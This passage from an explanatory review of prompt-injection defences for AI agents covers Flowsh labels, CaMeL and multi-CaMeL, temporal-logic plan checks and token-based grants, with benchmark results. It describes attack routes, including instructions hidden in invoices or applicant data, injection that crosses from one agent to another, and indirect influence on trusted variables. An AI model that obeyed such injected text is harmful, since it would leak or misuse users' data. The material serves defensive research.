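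Flowsh stores labels with the files, so the labels outlast the session. This closes the gap in the rule about combinations. If the assistant saves salaries in a summary on Monday, the summary is still restricted on Tuesday.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task, but the completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it needed 22.5 times fewer approvals, and the completion rate was 9.7 points lower. None of 19 attacks succeeded when Flowsh ran without approvals, even though the attacker could control everything the model wrote after the injection. This is stronger evidence than a test with fixed attack texts, because the result doesn't depend on how a particular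 model reacts.

The labels are coarse, however. Flowsh treats every file a command opens as read, and it gives everything from a site such as GitHub the same label, so it will sometimes ask for approval when no restricted data is involved.

### CaMeL: a plan that injected text can't change

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines labels with a fixed plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. A privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text whenever the program calls it. An interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy before every tool call. (CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", although holding one doesn't permit anything.)

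For an invoice, the program might read the file, extract the supplier and the amount, and request the payment. An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step, such as emailing the folder to a stranger, because the program was complete before any model read the invoice. It can still change the amount that the quarantined model extracts. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while agents completed about as many tasks as before.

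Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that this protection can fail when one CaMeL agent calls another. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague, and the applicant database contains an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first agent never shows this text to its privileged model, but it pastes the summary into the request it sends to a second agent. The second agent treats the whole request as its user's words and adds the email to its plan. The firm could make the same mistake in one line:

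```js
paymentAgent(`Pay this bill: ${invoiceText}`);
```

Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately:

```js
paymentAgent("Pay the bill in the variable.", { bill: invoiceText });
```

The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the data keeps its tags when it reaches the second agent. The test ran 949 attacks for each model and setting on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work.

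| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents crossed from one agent to another in this way. On a second benchmark, which covers industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing the data.

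Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without any policies on data, so the zeros show only that injected text didn't add or change steps. The tests didn't check whether CaMeL would keep the stationer's prices out of an email to the courier, which would depend on policies on who may read them. The interpreter can also miss indirect influence. Suppose a program sets `urgent` to false and changes it to true only if an invoice contains a certain word. If the word is absent, the interpreter may still treat `urgent` as trusted, although its value depends on the invoice.

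### Which calls, in what order and how often

Niyikiza acknowledges that the signed tokens don't restrict which of the permitted calls an agent makes, in what order, or how many times. The draft recommends rate limits, which reduce the damage, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out that these can't distinguish a legitimate call from an attacker's call within the same limit. In one of their tests, a baseline that limited only the lifetime and number of calls let eight calls through before its budget ran out.

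Order is easier to control if the agent writes its plan in advance. CaMeL's policies judge one call at a time, so Nikolaou and colleagues added a step that checks the whole program before any tool runs. It translates the program into a diagram of possible states and tests the diagram against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The firm could require

$$\mathbf{A}[\,\neg\,\text{pay}\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{order checked}\,],$$

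which means that on every path through the plan, no payment happens until the plan has checked the order. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path, and the model can try to repair the plan. The method may reject safe plans because it simplifies loops. The rule above would also let a plan check one order and then pay five invoices, so the firm would need a separate condition for each invoice.

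Niyikiza lists four other threats that the tokens don't address:

- a dishonest or compromised issuer of root grants
- an enforcement point that skips its checks
- a thief who steals an agent's private key
- an attacker who extracts the model's weights, system prompt or context and uses them to predict or manipulate it

Niyikiza's March version also listed an attacker who persuades the issuer to grant too much. The June version omits this threat, although the tokens still can't prevent it. At the firm, an email might convince the bookkeeper to add a fourth supplier, and the bank would then correctly enforce the new limits on every payment the attacker requested.
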